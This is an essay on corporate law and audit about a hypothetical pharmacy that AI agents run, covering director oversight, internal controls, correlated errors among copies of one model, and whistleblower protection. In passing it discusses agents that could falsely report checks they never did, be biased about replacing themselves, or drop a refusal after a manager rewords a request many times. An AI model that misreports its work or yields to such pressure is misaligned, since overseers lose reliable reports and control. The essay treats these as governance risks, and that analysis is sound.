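Section 141(b) of the Delaware Code (*§ 141. Board of directors*) requires directors to be natural persons, so AI agents cannot hold any of the seven seats on Larkmoor's board. The next section, on officers, has no such requirement. It refers to a "person" who may hold several offices at once, and a court would probably conclude that software cannot hold one because the law does not recognise it as any kind of person. But the legislature has never said so directly.

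Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports that officers, employees or board committees present to it. The protection extends to reports from any other person whom the company chose with reasonable care, on matters that the director reasonably believes are within that person's expertise. For example, the section protects a director who approves a loan in good faith based on the finance chief's honest but mistaken report.

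An AI agent's report does not fit this list well. The agent is not an officer, a committee or, on an ordinary reading, an employee, and it is not a "person" with professional competence. Petrin concludes that AI tools fall outside provisions of this kind. That seems right for advice, such as an agent's opinion that the company's dispensing is safe, but less convincing for records, because section 141(e) does not require a human to have made them. If Larkmoor's directors rely on a stock ledger that agents keep, they rely on the corporation's records, just as they would if a clerk had typed the entries. An agent can easily put records and opinions in one document, and a court would have to decide where one ends and the other begins.

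The directors can get the protection more simply if the supervising pharmacist presents the agents' safety summary to the board as her own report, because they are then relying on an employee. *McDonald's* supports their reliance even if she did a poor job, since a board can rely in good faith on an officer when it has no reason to know that the officer's oversight is inadequate. The directors would lose this protection if they knew that she forwarded the summaries unread.

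Directors who rely on an AI agent without this protection do not automatically breach their duties. The business judgment rule still applies, and in oversight cases a shareholder still has to prove bad faith. Petrin proposes that directors follow, by analogy, the conditions for relying on experts: use the output in good faith, check that the system can handle the question, and choose the system with care. Legislators could write those conditions into section 141(e), perhaps adding that the company must test the system regularly. This would reward boards that test their agents, but it would also give them another document they could use to avoid accountability.

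Petrin also describes what may be the first judgment to comment directly on directors' use of AI, the Federal Court of Australia's 2026 decision in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier*. The court had no objection to directors using AI to navigate board papers, but held that AI could not replace their own reading and judgment. It also rejected the volume of information as an excuse for not keeping up. Australian decisions do not bind Delaware's courts. Directors can also read long board papers, whereas nobody could read everything that Larkmoor's agents record.

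### Delegation and abdication

A board can delegate much of its authority but cannot give it all up. The leading Delaware case is *Grimes v. Donald* (1996). James Donald, the chief executive of DSC Communications, had a contract that entitled him to a large payment if, in his own good-faith judgment, the board interfered unreasonably with his running of the company. A shareholder argued that the directors had abdicated their authority by agreeing to this contract. The Delaware Supreme Court accepted that directors may not delegate the duties central to managing the company, but rejected the claim. It reasoned that the board could still overrule Donald, even if the contract might make doing so expensive, and that an informed decision to delegate is itself a business judgment.

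In *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984), quoted in H2O's *Stone v. Ritter (Del. 2006)*, the Delaware Supreme Court held that the business judgment rule does not protect directors who abdicate their functions or who fail to act without having consciously decided not to.

Under *Grimes*, Larkmoor's board can let agents set prices, choose suppliers and answer customers, because it can change their instructions or switch them off. But the board could not sign a contract that required it to carry out whatever an AI system decided. The legal scholar Katja Langenbucher similarly argues that boards delegating decisions to AI must keep some discretion to overrule it.

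The law is less clear when the board keeps that discretion but cannot realistically use it. If Larkmoor's directors switched off the agents, 12 people would have to run a national pharmacy the next morning. *Grimes* suggests that a high cost of intervening does not amount to abdication, so the directors are probably safe in law. In practice, they depend on the agents more than DSC's board depended on Donald, whom it could have replaced with another executive. A board that took its authority seriously would keep a second supplier of agents or a plan for shutting down part of the business safely.

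### Four hundred unread warnings

Suppose an update to Larkmoor's labelling software mistakenly changes the instructions on a drug's labels from once a week to once a day. The agents that check the labels against doctors' prescriptions detect the mismatch 400 times in six weeks. Each time, they log a warning and, as instructed, let the order go out. No human reads the log. Several patients are poisoned, Larkmoor pays them $30 million, and a shareholder brings a derivative suit to recover the money from the directors.

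A court would first ask how important the risk was to the business. Sending out correctly labelled medicines matters as much to an online pharmacy as food safety does to an ice cream maker. It is also a legal requirement, so mislabelling is the kind of compliance risk that a board should monitor under *Marchand*.

The court would then ask whether the directors tried to set up a reporting system. If they had spent their meetings on sales and never discussed dispensing errors, the complaint would closely resemble the one in the Blue Bell case and would probably survive a motion to dismiss. The log would not help their defense, because nobody had designed it to bring information to the board.

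Suppose instead that Larkmoor had a safety committee. Every quarter, the supervising pharmacist gave it a report that the agents had compiled from customers' complaints, but nobody had thought to include the agents' own warnings. That is a bad reporting system, but the directors tried to have one. *Caremark* and *Stone* protect directors whose system misses something, so the shareholder would probably lose.

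The shareholder could still argue that the directors ignored red flags. A Delaware decision that Petrin quotes describes these as warnings waved in a director's face or "visible to the careful observer", and the shareholder would say that 400 identical entries fit that description. The directors would reply that they never saw the entries. Under *McDonald's*, a shareholder has to plead facts suggesting that the particular director or officer knew of evidence of misconduct and consciously did nothing. For some other purpose, the law might treat the company as knowing what was in its own systems, but that would not mean that any one director had acted in bad faith.

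The 400 warnings made up about one in 63,000 of the entries the agents logged in those six weeks, and a random sample like the finance chief's would have had only a 4% chance of including any of them. A simple program that counted repeated warnings would have found them at once. Failing to use such a cheap safeguard looks negligent, but negligence is not enough for liability.

The result could be the opposite if a consultant had written to the directors in the spring that no one read the agents' warnings, and the directors had done nothing. The shareholder could then argue that they consciously failed to monitor the system, even though the agents, the log and the injuries were the same. Directors who understand this may prefer not to commission a consultant. *Caremark* reduces that incentive by requiring directors to try to stay informed, but a modest effort is enough.

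The supervising pharmacist and the chief executive are more exposed to liability than the directors, because labelling clearly falls within their areas of responsibility. If the system had emailed the pharmacist about the mismatch and she had missed the message among thousands of others, she would have been careless. If she had turned off the alerts because she was tired of them, a court might find that she had chosen not to know.

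If the board had its safety committee and nobody had warned the directors or officers, Larkmoor would pay the patients and no individual would owe the company anything. The same legal test applies to a pharmacy with human staff, and its directors might escape liability too. But it is hard to imagine human staff noticing a poisonous label 400 times without anyone calling the pharmacist. Delaware law has never had to require that call. Larkmoor would have to build a substitute, such as an instruction to stop the order and page a human after the second identical warning.

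### Could an AI agent owe fiduciary duties?

Some scholars would make the AI agent itself a fiduciary. The law professor Robert Rhee has addressed whether this is possible and where the law should allow it. His *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?* (2026) argues that anyone or anything running a firm should owe duties and be held accountable for them. This principle is central to the dispute over Argentina's plan for companies without humans. An AI manager would have to be a legal person. Its owners would set its fiduciary duties by contract, approve certain matters themselves, monitor it and keep the power to remove it.

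An AI agent could plausibly fulfill much of the duty of care, since it can read every page of a merger agreement and every entry in the log. Loyalty is harder to judge. An agent has no relatives whose businesses it might favor, but it may have been trained by a company that does business with its employer. If Larkmoor's agents had to recommend whether to replace themselves with a rival developer's cheaper model, a court would want to know whether their training had biased the recommendation.

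Holding the agent accountable is even harder. Oversight liability depends on bad faith, and no court has decided what it would mean for software to *consciously* ignore a warning. If the agent lost the case, it would have no money to pay damages unless the law made someone fund it. Of the usual remedies, only removal would clearly work. Rhee's safeguards therefore depend mostly on the owners, who have to draft the agent's duties and monitor it. They would have a reason to do so if they could be liable to outsiders. Delaware's draft bill for AI-managed companies also places duties on the owner.

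This could work where one person owns the firm, but not at Larkmoor, whose shareholders trade their stock every day and could not supervise anything. That difference supports Rhee's proposal in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* (2025) to confine AI managers to private firms that are not corporations. The law already lets nonhuman legal persons manage such firms, and Rhee argues that mistakes in corporations could do more damage to the wider economy.

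A firm's legal form is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. If Larkmoor bought out its shareholders and became a private limited liability company, its labels could still poison just as many people. Delaware also lets such companies eliminate their managers' fiduciary duties by agreement, so the duties Rhee wants would exist only if the owners chose to write them in. The restriction protects investors who cannot monitor an AI manager, but it protects customers much less.

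*Beyond Human Oversight* (Daeenabi, 2025) goes further and proposes amending the requirement that directors be natural persons so that any corporation could choose to have AI directors alongside human ones. It argues that AI directors can do useful things humans cannot, that the usual justifications for the requirement fail, and that companies should be free to design their own boards. The amendment would be simple to draft.

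An AI director at Larkmoor might well have found the 400 warnings, but an AI adviser without a vote could also have found them and told the seven humans. Delaware law already allows such an adviser, so an argument for an AI director has to justify giving it a vote. Directors sometimes have to decide whether the company should sue one of its own executives, and judges assess their impartiality by looking at their lives. In *Marchand*, the Delaware Supreme Court doubted that one director could be impartial about suing Blue Bell's chief executive because he owed his whole career to the man's family. To assess an AI director's impartiality, a court would have to examine its training, the instructions it received and who could replace it. Judges could do this, but they have no experience of it. If several directors ran on the same model, their votes would also not be independent of one another.

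### Dropping human checks

Fagan (2026) argues in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that once AI outperforms human specialists at a task, directors might not need to have humans check its work. Fagan's example is a company whose software prepares tax returns. If the software is better than human tax specialists, directors could meet their duties by making sure that it stays better, perhaps just by keeping it up to date. Directors are already allowed to trust honest subordinates, and Fagan would extend this trust to algorithms as long as the directors have good-faith reasons for confidence.

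Fagan is probably right about much routine checking. If agents misread one prescription in a million and pharmacists misread one in 10,000, having a pharmacist reread every prescription would mostly waste her time and might introduce new mistakes. But an average error rate is a poor guide to how the errors are distributed. Human mistakes tend to be scattered, while one bad update can make every agent print the same wrong label. Directors also know that AI systems sometimes record things that did not happen, so they have a continuing reason for caution that they would not have with an honest clerk.

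The dosing error shows a further limit to the argument. Larkmoor's agents checked labels better than people did, and they caught the mistake every time. No human needed to repeat their work, but someone, or some other part of the system, needed the authority to stop the shipments. A board could use Fagan's argument to defend cutting the people who reread prescriptions much more easily than to defend also cutting the people who received the warnings.

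### Moving liability to the company or its directors

Petrin doubts that AI has yet transformed fiduciary duties. Courts can usually trace harm from AI to something a company did wrong in designing, choosing or supervising the system. A British Columbia tribunal, for example, held Air Canada responsible for false information from its website chatbot without asking whether the chatbot itself was at fault. Gaps in liability should be rare, arising mainly where everyone took reasonable care and the harm was unforeseeable, or where the law requires knowledge or intent that no one had. In the longer run, Petrin expects AI to push the law towards holding companies liable for failures of their systems, with managers' personal fault playing only a marginal role.

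This describes Larkmoor's position fairly well, since the patients can recover from the company without proving what any director knew. The gap is in oversight liability within the company, which requires knowledge that AI agents make directors and officers less likely to have. If company liability replaced personal liability altogether, the shareholders would bear the $30 million while the executives who chose the cheap monitoring system kept their bonuses. The board could cut their pay or dismiss them, but it might itself have approved the system.

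ECGI's *Self-Driving Corporations?* considers what should happen if companies eventually replace their boards with AI. It suggests strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for the algorithms' unlawful acts, combined with compulsory insurance, or alternatively making shareholders personally liable for their share of the harm. Insurance would ensure victims were paid even if the company had few assets. Insurers would also have a financial reason to ask who reads the warnings, although they would struggle at first to price risks with so little history.

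Kanojia's *Fiduciary Black Boxes* proposes that the law presume directors were negligent if an AI system does something that would breach a human officer's fiduciary duty. Directors could rebut this presumption by showing that they had proper controls, risk analysis and procedures for escalating problems. Boards would have to carry out and record regular audits of their algorithms, and a capped indemnity, similar to directors' insurance, would set the company's financial exposure in advance.

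Shifting the burden of proof makes sense because the company, not its shareholders, holds the logs. Larkmoor's directors would have to explain why 400 warnings led to no action, and they could no longer defend themselves by saying they did not know. But the presumption applies only if a human officer would have been liable for the same conduct, and under *McDonald's* an officer is liable for poor oversight only if he acted in bad faith. A court would have to imagine a human officer who saw the warnings and shipped the medicine anyway, or lawmakers would have to define the trigger by what the system did.

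Delaware charter provisions that exempt directors from paying damages for negligence would also limit the proposal. Unless the legislature disallowed these provisions for AI systems, shareholders could prove negligence and still collect nothing. A low cap could also make a careful monitoring system look like a poor investment, for example if Larkmoor could limit its exposure to $5 million for an error that cost $30 million. The audits would be worth requiring even without the indemnity, because a director who has read that nobody monitors the warnings can no longer claim ignorance.

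## Internal audit and the separation of duties

Nobody at Larkmoor was responsible for checking whether anyone read the agents' warnings. In most large companies, this would be the job of internal audit, a department that tests the company's procedures and tells the board which ones fail. Many of those procedures rely on separation of duties, dividing a task so that no one person can both carry out and conceal a wrongful transaction. For example, the clerk who adds a supplier to the payment system should not also pay it.

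Both safeguards need a checker with independent judgment, and Larkmoor's identical agents can hardly check one another independently. Suppose the company also has a human chief auditor, one of its 12 employees, and her staff are 50 more copies of the same agent.

### Who tests the controls

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, codified as *Management assessment of internal controls*, requires a listed company's annual report to include management's assessment of the company's controls over financial reporting. The company's auditor must attest to that assessment, except at smaller companies and "emerging growth companies", a category for recently listed firms. Section 302 requires two officers to sign for the controls, and section 404 adds a test that an outsider can repeat.

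The Act does not define a good control. Most American companies measure theirs against a 2013 framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body funded by five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. The framework has 17 principles in five groups: the control environment (the company's values, structure and staff), risk assessment, control activities such as approvals and reconciliations, information and communication, and monitoring. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) applies these principles to AI, including AI agents. This publication is guidance, which KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) distinguishes from the framework, which sets authoritative expectations.

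The outside auditor follows *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Act created to supervise auditors. The auditor looks for material weaknesses, meaning flaws in the controls that leave a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement in the accounts. A single material weakness makes the controls ineffective, even if the accounts turn out to be correct. If Larkmoor's payment agents would approve any large invoice in the right format, the company could have a material weakness before anyone sent a false invoice.

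### To whom the chief auditor reports

The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have an internal audit function. The profession's own rules, the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), have the chief auditor report directly to the board. The board approves her appointment and removal and should sometimes meet her without senior managers present. For everyday administration, she usually reports to a manager, preferably the chief executive.

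The board's role matters because an auditor often tests the work of people who could damage her career. The Institute warns about managers who block access to records, cut the audit budget or press auditors to change their findings. It also gives the example of a chief auditor who reports to the chief financial officer and audits the treasury, which the financial officer runs.

An AI agent has no career to protect, but managers can influence it more directly. If Larkmoor's finance chief can edit the auditing agents' instructions, she can tell them to ignore supplier rebates without a human auditor's agreement. She could also limit which records they see, or move them to a cheaper model that misses more. To keep the agents independent, the board would have to give the chief auditor control over their instructions, data and choice of model, and prevent the finance chief from changing any of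 them. Companies can do this under existing rules, and it would cost little.

### Rules written for human checkers

The PCAOB tells the outside auditor to assess whether a control would work if "persons possessing the necessary authority and competence" operated it as prescribed, and then to check that the person who actually operates it has both. An auditor could instead treat an AI agent as an automated control, which, under the standard, generally carries less risk as long as the company's general controls over its technology are effective. That is reasonable for a program that adds up invoices the same way every time, but COSO describes generative AI as probabilistic, capable of being "confidently wrong" and liable to change when a vendor updates it. An auditor who treated Larkmoor's agents as ordinary automation might therefore test them less than she would test a clerk.

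Objectivity is harder to assess than competence. The outside auditor may use internal auditors' work to reduce her own, but not if their objectivity is low, however competent they are. The Institute of Internal Auditors warns of self-review bias, the tendency to overlook mistakes in one's own work, and presumes that an auditor lacks objectivity about any activity she was responsible for in the previous 12 months. A new copy of Larkmoor's model satisfies the 12-month rule because it has had no earlier responsibilities, but it would probably have made the same mistakes as the copy it is auditing.

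Other rules use rotation to bring in someone new. The lead partner on a listed company's audit must step down after five years. Many banks make staff in sensitive jobs take two consecutive weeks off, so that a colleague does their work and may find anything they were hiding. Moving Larkmoor's books from one agent to another would help if the problem lay in the first agent's notes or stored instructions, but it would do little about a weakness in the model that both agents share.

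The auditor must also evaluate whether top management has sound integrity and ethical values, often called the tone at the top. A chief executive sets the tone for 3,000 clerks through speeches, promotions and the conduct he tolerates, and auditors can only infer how the clerks take it. At Larkmoor, much of the tone is in the agents' written instructions. An auditor can read these and notice if they mention delivery targets 12 times and accuracy once. But the agents' conduct also depends on the developer's training, and she cannot read its effects in the same way.

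COSO's principle of accountability relies on disciplining people. The guidance calls for performance reviews, retraining and consequences for people who misuse AI or supervise it negligently. It also calls for every AI tool to have a named owner with the authority to change it. Larkmoor could fairly hold an owner accountable for turning off an alert, but not for missing one agent's odd decision when the company has 250 agents for every employee.

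The Institute of Internal Auditors requires auditors to show "professional courage", which means reporting the truth even if it harms them. An AI agent might report an awkward finding more readily than a frightened junior auditor, because it has nothing to lose. But courage also means refusing when a manager insists that a finding be dropped, and an agent that follows instructions well may drop it at once.

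US auditors have little official guidance on using AI. According to CalCPA's *AI Standard Setting Regulation in Audit*, the PCAOB's recent amendments on technology do not specifically cover AI, and accounting firms assume that the older standards allow it if they validate the results. Fieldguide, a company that sells audit software, reports that the PCAOB has issued no AI-specific standard or staff guidance. The UK's audit regulator, by contrast, has issued guidance on using generative AI and AI agents in audits. Prickett's *Auditors who use AI cannot blame the tech for mistakes* reports that firms will remain responsible for the results.

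### Why a second person helps

Separation of duties usually means that different people authorise, make and record a payment. One person acting alone can then steal only by getting past the others, who also have a good chance of noticing an honest mistake.

A thief can also recruit the employees who hold the other duties, but everyone approached learns of the plan, and even those who agree to help may later testify. If a scheme needs four accomplices and each independently has a one-in-four chance of refusing, all four will agree only about 32% of the time.

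Employees sometimes collude, especially when a superior asks them to. Separation of duties did not stop the 15 HealthSouth executives who pleaded guilty to fraud. The PCAOB considers management override of controls an important risk in every company, and it regards any fraud by senior managers, however small, as an indicator of a material weakness.

A dishonest manager who needs several agents to cooperate is much less likely to be refused if they are all copies of one model. If the model would refuse a quarter of such requests, and its copies would all decide alike, four copies would all go along with 75% of them. The manager can also try again. If each rewording of a request had an independent 5% chance of succeeding, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed about 92% of the time. Asking 50 bookkeepers to falsify an account would be reckless, but a manager could ask one agent 50 times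 in an afternoon. Larkmoor could make this much riskier by sending every refusal straight to the chief auditor, in a log that other managers could not edit.

### The arithmetic for copies of one model

The same problem affects honest mistakes. Suppose that each of two checkers misses an error with probability p. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability p². If their misses have correlation r, the probability is

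p² + r·p(1 − p)

This follows from scoring each checker 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both miss, so its average is the probability of a double miss. That average equals the product of the two averages, p², plus the covariance of the scores, which measures how much they vary together. Each score has variance p(1 − p), so the covariance is r·p(1 − p).

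If each checker misses 2% of errors, then out of 10,000 errors a single checker would miss 200. The benefit of adding a second one depends heavily on the correlation:

| Correlation between misses | Chance that both miss | Errors missed out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% | 4 |
| 0.02 | 0.08% | 8 |
| 0.2 | 0.43% | 43 |
| 0.6 | 1.2% | 122 |
| 1 | 2% | 200 |

If the two checkers' misses have a correlation of 0.6, about 30 times as many errors get past both as when their misses are independent. Even a correlation of 0.02 roughly doubles the number. The calculation is more sensitive to correlation when the checkers are more accurate, because p², the chance that both miss an error if their misses are independent, shrinks much faster than p, the chance that one checker misses it.

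If the two checkers missed errors independently, the second would catch 98% of the errors the first missed. If their misses had a correlation of 0.6, the second would catch only 39%.

Adding more copies may not help. Suppose the correlation of 0.6 arises because every copy misses certain errors, while each copy misses others at random. The errors that every copy misses would then make up about 1.2% of the total. Two copies would miss 122 of the 10,000 errors, and a thousand copies would still miss 121. A company could therefore truthfully report having 1,000 reviewers even though 998 of them added almost nothing.

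Nobody knows the right correlation for Larkmoor. It would be less than 1, because copies of a model can give different answers to the same question, and the reviewing agents have different instructions from the agents they check. It would probably be low for random slips and high for mistakes of interpretation. For example, if one copy misunderstands the rule for when a supplier's rebate counts as income, the others are likely to misunderstand it too.

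### Evidence on shared mistakes

Even people who work separately tend to make the same mistakes. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from one specification, then ran the versions on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same case far more often than they would have if the failures had been independent. Human checkers' errors are therefore correlated too, so the fair comparison for Larkmoor is with two clerks whose blind spots partly overlap.

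Different AI models often make the same mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, well above what guessing would produce. Errors were more correlated between models with the same developer or architecture, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

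The 60% measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, whereas r in the formula depends on how often both are wrong about the same question. The tests also did not involve checking invoices, but they do suggest that a company cannot assume two models are independent just because it bought them from different developers.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models used as graders gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Models' mistakes also became more alike as the models became more capable. If that trend continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a second model will catch a smaller share of those that remain.

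### Who can change the agents' instructions

Larkmoor could assign payment and review to different agents and still leave both duties with one person. If the same engineer writes the instructions for both groups, she can have the first group pay a supplier she owns and the second ignore the payment. A list of who holds the passwords would reveal this overlap, even if a chart of the agents did not.

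COSO's guidance separates the power to configure an AI system from the authority to review or approve its output. In its example, an agent that reconciles accounts posts an entry by itself only if its confidence in the match exceeds a tested threshold, and sends all other entries to a person. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and someone then checks a sample of the new postings. Without the approval requirement, one employee could lower the threshold from 95% to 60% and remove thousands of entries from human review without handling any of them.

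Agents can also weaken the separation of duties without anyone intending it. COSO warns that agents that route work may create hidden conflicts, for example by sending a purchase and its approval to the same place. It recommends simulating routing changes before they take effect. The Center for Audit Quality, an American group that represents audit firms, suggests in its newsletter *Audit Committee Insights* (2026) that audit committees ask how management identifies where AI and automation may be weakening the separation of duties.

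Larkmoor may not have enough people to divide the important powers. It needs someone to configure the paying agents, someone to configure the reviewing agents, someone to approve changes and someone to audit all three, and most of its 12 employees have other jobs. The PCAOB recognises that a small, simple company may have too few accounting staff to separate every duty and may use alternative controls. But Larkmoor's auditor should hesitate to treat it as a small company, because it has very few accounting staff but as many transactions as a national pharmacy.

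### Checkers built on different models

Larkmoor's simplest improvement would be to have a model from another developer review the payments. If this reduced the correlation from 0.6 to 0.2, errors that got past both checkers would fall from 122 to 43 out of 10,000. The second model could be somewhat less accurate than the first and still be the better reviewer. The company would have to pay two suppliers and let the second one see its data, but it would have a replacement if the first model failed.

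COSO recommends comparing the output of "independent" models, but does not explain how a company can tell whether they are independent. Larkmoor could measure this by putting 1,000 false invoices through the system and counting how many both models miss. If each model missed 20 and their errors were independent, they would both miss fewer than one of the same invoices on average. If they missed 12 of the same invoices, the correlation between their errors would be about 0.6 and the second model would be adding little.

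Planted errors also show whether an auditing agent does the work it reports. An agent that records 5,000 completed checks after reading only the first line of each invoice may leave a convincing file, but it will miss the planted errors that appear lower down. But people can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, and an agent that recognises a planted invoice may check it more carefully than usual. The chief auditor should therefore plant new errors regularly, keep them secret from whoever configures the agents, and remove them before they reach the accounts.

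An ordinary program can be a better check on an AI system than another AI model, because it fails in different ways from the system it checks. It can compare every payment with the bank's record, though it cannot judge whether a contract is suspicious. COSO gives an illustrative example of an AI system that estimated expenses from past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, the system stopped recording the monthly expense. The accounting team caught the omission in its usual month-end comparison of actual and expected figures, which did not depend on the AI system's reasoning.

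AI could still make auditing much more thorough. Auditors traditionally test samples, but the law firm King & Spalding notes that accounting firms have begun to test every journal entry a company makes. An AI auditor could examine every action that Larkmoor's agents log, which no human department could do. The checkers share some blind spots, but giving up AI auditing for that reason would be a mistake. Larkmoor needs to find those blind spots and cover them with a different kind of check.

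### Logs that nobody can quietly change

All these checks depend on records, and a firm run by agents can change its records as quickly as it makes them. A common safeguard is to give each log entry a hash, a short code that a program calculates from the entry and the previous entry's hash. Changing an old entry changes its hash and every later one. If Larkmoor sends the latest hash to its outside auditor each hour, the auditor can detect any rewriting of last month's log.

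For high-impact uses, COSO suggests that companies log the instructions an AI system received, the tools it used, its outputs and its model version. An investigator with this information could rerun a disputed decision. She might get a different answer, because the model's output varies, but 100 repetitions would show whether the original decision was typical.

A log of this kind proves that nobody has altered an entry since the agent made it, but not that the entry was true. It also cannot show actions the system never logged, such as a manager's phone call to a supplier. The auditor still needs evidence from outside the company.

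### What human spot checks can add

Outside auditors traditionally learn how a company works through a walkthrough, in which they follow one transaction from start to finish and question the staff at each step. The PCAOB encourages questions that go beyond the single transaction, because a clerk may mention a shortcut that no manual describes. An agent can answer such questions fluently, but its account may not match what it did. The PCAOB's standard already partly guards against this, since auditors cannot rely on answers alone and the strongest kind of test is to perform the control again. At Larkmoor, the auditor would have to perform the control herself or use different software.

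COSO makes a similar distinction for managers. When an AI system matches accounting entries to documents, a manager who matches some of the entries again herself is an additional control. If she approves the result after seeing only the system's output, the company is relying on the AI. Her signature looks the same in the file, but it gives almost no protection against an error the system missed.

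People are most useful where automated checkers disagree. Suppose Larkmoor used two different models to check the 600,000 actions its agents log each day, and the models disagreed about one action in 1,000. Reviewing the 600 daily disagreements at two minutes each would take 20 hours, or between three and four full-time employees. Larkmoor could afford this, but it would be hiring people to do work it had just automated. Managers would be tempted to narrow the definition of a disagreement until one person could handle the list.

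With this method, people also never see the errors that both models miss, so reviewers should check some random entries that every agent approved. Nearly all of these entries will be correct and they will look dull, so reviewers will probably become less attentive as the weeks pass. Planted errors can test the reviewers as well as the agents.

More human review may not solve the problem if the agents work much faster than their supervisors. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that the usual ways of controlling someone who acts for another, such as monitoring, incentives and enforcement, may not work when agents make decisions people cannot interpret, at a speed and scale people cannot match. This is a strong objection to checking everything by hand, but a weaker one to limiting what an agent can do before anyone checks. A rule that no agent can pay a new supplier more than $10,000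 in its first week gives human reviewers time to work, though legitimate suppliers would sometimes have to wait for their money.

### Outside auditors and resident examiners

Someone outside Larkmoor also needs to test these arrangements, because the company chooses the models, writes the instructions and decides what to log. For now, section 404 assigns much of this testing to the accounting firm that attests to the controls. In May 2026 the SEC proposed requiring attestations from fewer companies. According to Weaver's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings*, the change would mainly affect companies with a public float (the value of the shares that outsiders hold) between $75 million and $2 billion. Management would still have to assess the controls. Newly listed companies of any size would be exempt from attestation for five years, according to Morrison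 Foerster's *SEC Proposes Streamlined Filer Status Categories*.

Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, wrote to the SEC that under its proposal about 81% of the domestic companies the SEC analysed would not need an attestation. Georgiev supports simpler categories but argues that Congress meant the exemption for new companies to be temporary, and that the proposal would make exemption the norm for most listed companies. An advisory council of audit committee members at the Center for Audit Quality also called the $2 billion threshold too broad, though it supported other efforts to reduce the burden on companies.

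The case for the proposal is that attestation is expensive and investors have less to lose in smaller companies. But the value of a company's shares is a poor guide to how far it has automated its controls. If Larkmoor had a public float of $1.5 billion, two executives could assess a system that agents operated and other agents tested, and no outside accountant would have to check their conclusion. The SEC could keep requiring attestation from companies that rely on AI for their main financial controls. It would then have to define reliance, and companies would arrange their reviews to fall just outside the definition. A reasonable starting point for that definition would be COSO's distinction between approving an AI system's output and repeating its work.

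An annual attestation also comes late for a firm like Larkmoor, whose model might change three times between audits. Federal examiners work permanently inside the largest American banks. Under the same arrangement, an examiner at Larkmoor could plant errors without warning, see each model update before it took effect and ask why a threshold had changed.

Examiners who work on site can still miss important information. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on derivatives trades made through its London office, although it had resident federal examiners. Senate investigators later found that the bank had left data about the portfolio out of its regular reports to its regulator. Larkmoor's examiner would need direct access to the logs, because a summary prepared by the company's agents could also omit important data, deliberately or by mistake.

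Examiners' publication terms matter as much as their access. Larkmoor could fairly ask to remove patients' names and trade secrets from a report. If it could also remove findings, or delay them until after it had sold new shares, investors might learn about a weakness too late. A sensible agreement would limit deletions to listed categories, mark where they occurred and let the examiner send the full version to the board and the regulator. The company should not be able to end the arrangement over a report it disliked, because a private examiner it pays and can dismiss would have much the same reason to hold back criticism as an internal auditor who reports to the finance chief.

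## Whistleblower protection and the employee who refuses

Many frauds come to light outside audits and examinations, when an employee doing ordinary work notices something wrong and refuses to go along with it or tells someone. The law encourages such employees by protecting them from retaliation and sometimes by paying them. Both incentives assume that the employee is a human who needs to earn a living.

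Suppose Larkmoor's chief executive has the agents bill Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, for refills that no patient ordered. In a pharmacy run by people, dozens of billing clerks would handle the false claims. A clerk who recognised them would know that her manager could dismiss her for complaining. Whistleblower law tries to encourage her to report them anyway, by promising to restore her job if she loses it and offering her a share of any money the government recovers. At Larkmoor, software would handle the claims. It has no job to lose, and a manager who disliked its objections could rewrite its instructions.

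### Whom the statutes protect

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids listed companies from dismissing, demoting, threatening or harassing "an employee" for reporting what she reasonably believes to be mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or a breach of the SEC's rules. She may report to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor. If the company retaliates, she can win back her job and her lost pay. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reinstatement and substantial damages are the usual remedies in such statutes.

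The Supreme Court has interpreted section 806 broadly. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), it extended the protection to people who work for a listed company's private contractors. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), it held that a whistleblower need not prove that her employer meant to retaliate, only that her report contributed to its decision. Under *Murray*, a Larkmoor employee whose shifts an AI agent cut after she complained would not have to show what the agent intended. But if an AI agent made the complaint instead, it would have no job or pay for a court to restore.

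The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added financial rewards for whistleblowers. An "individual" who gives the SEC original information can receive 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, if they exceed $1 million. A customer or supplier could qualify as well as an employee. The SEC's rules exclude companies and other entities, so software is unlikely to qualify. The programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023, according to *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026).

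The False Claims Act, which would apply to the Medicare bills, protects any "employee, contractor, or agent" from retaliation. In law, an agent is a person who acts on another's behalf, and a court would almost certainly not extend the protection to software just because the technology industry calls some software "agents".

European law covers more people but is more explicit in requiring them to be human. The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive defines a "reporting person" as a "natural person" who learned of a breach through work. The definition includes contractors, trainees, shareholders, job applicants and former staff. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the directive to reports of infringements of that Act but does not change who is protected.

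The directive also requires companies to set up internal reporting channels, but generally only if they have at least 50 workers. If Larkmoor operated in Europe, it would fall far below that threshold with its 12 employees, even though it does as much business as a company with thousands.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, protects a much smaller group of "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents at a company that develops such models. That could include a safety researcher at the firm that built Larkmoor's agents, but nobody at Larkmoor. California's general employment law protects "an employee" who refuses to take part in something unlawful or reports it.

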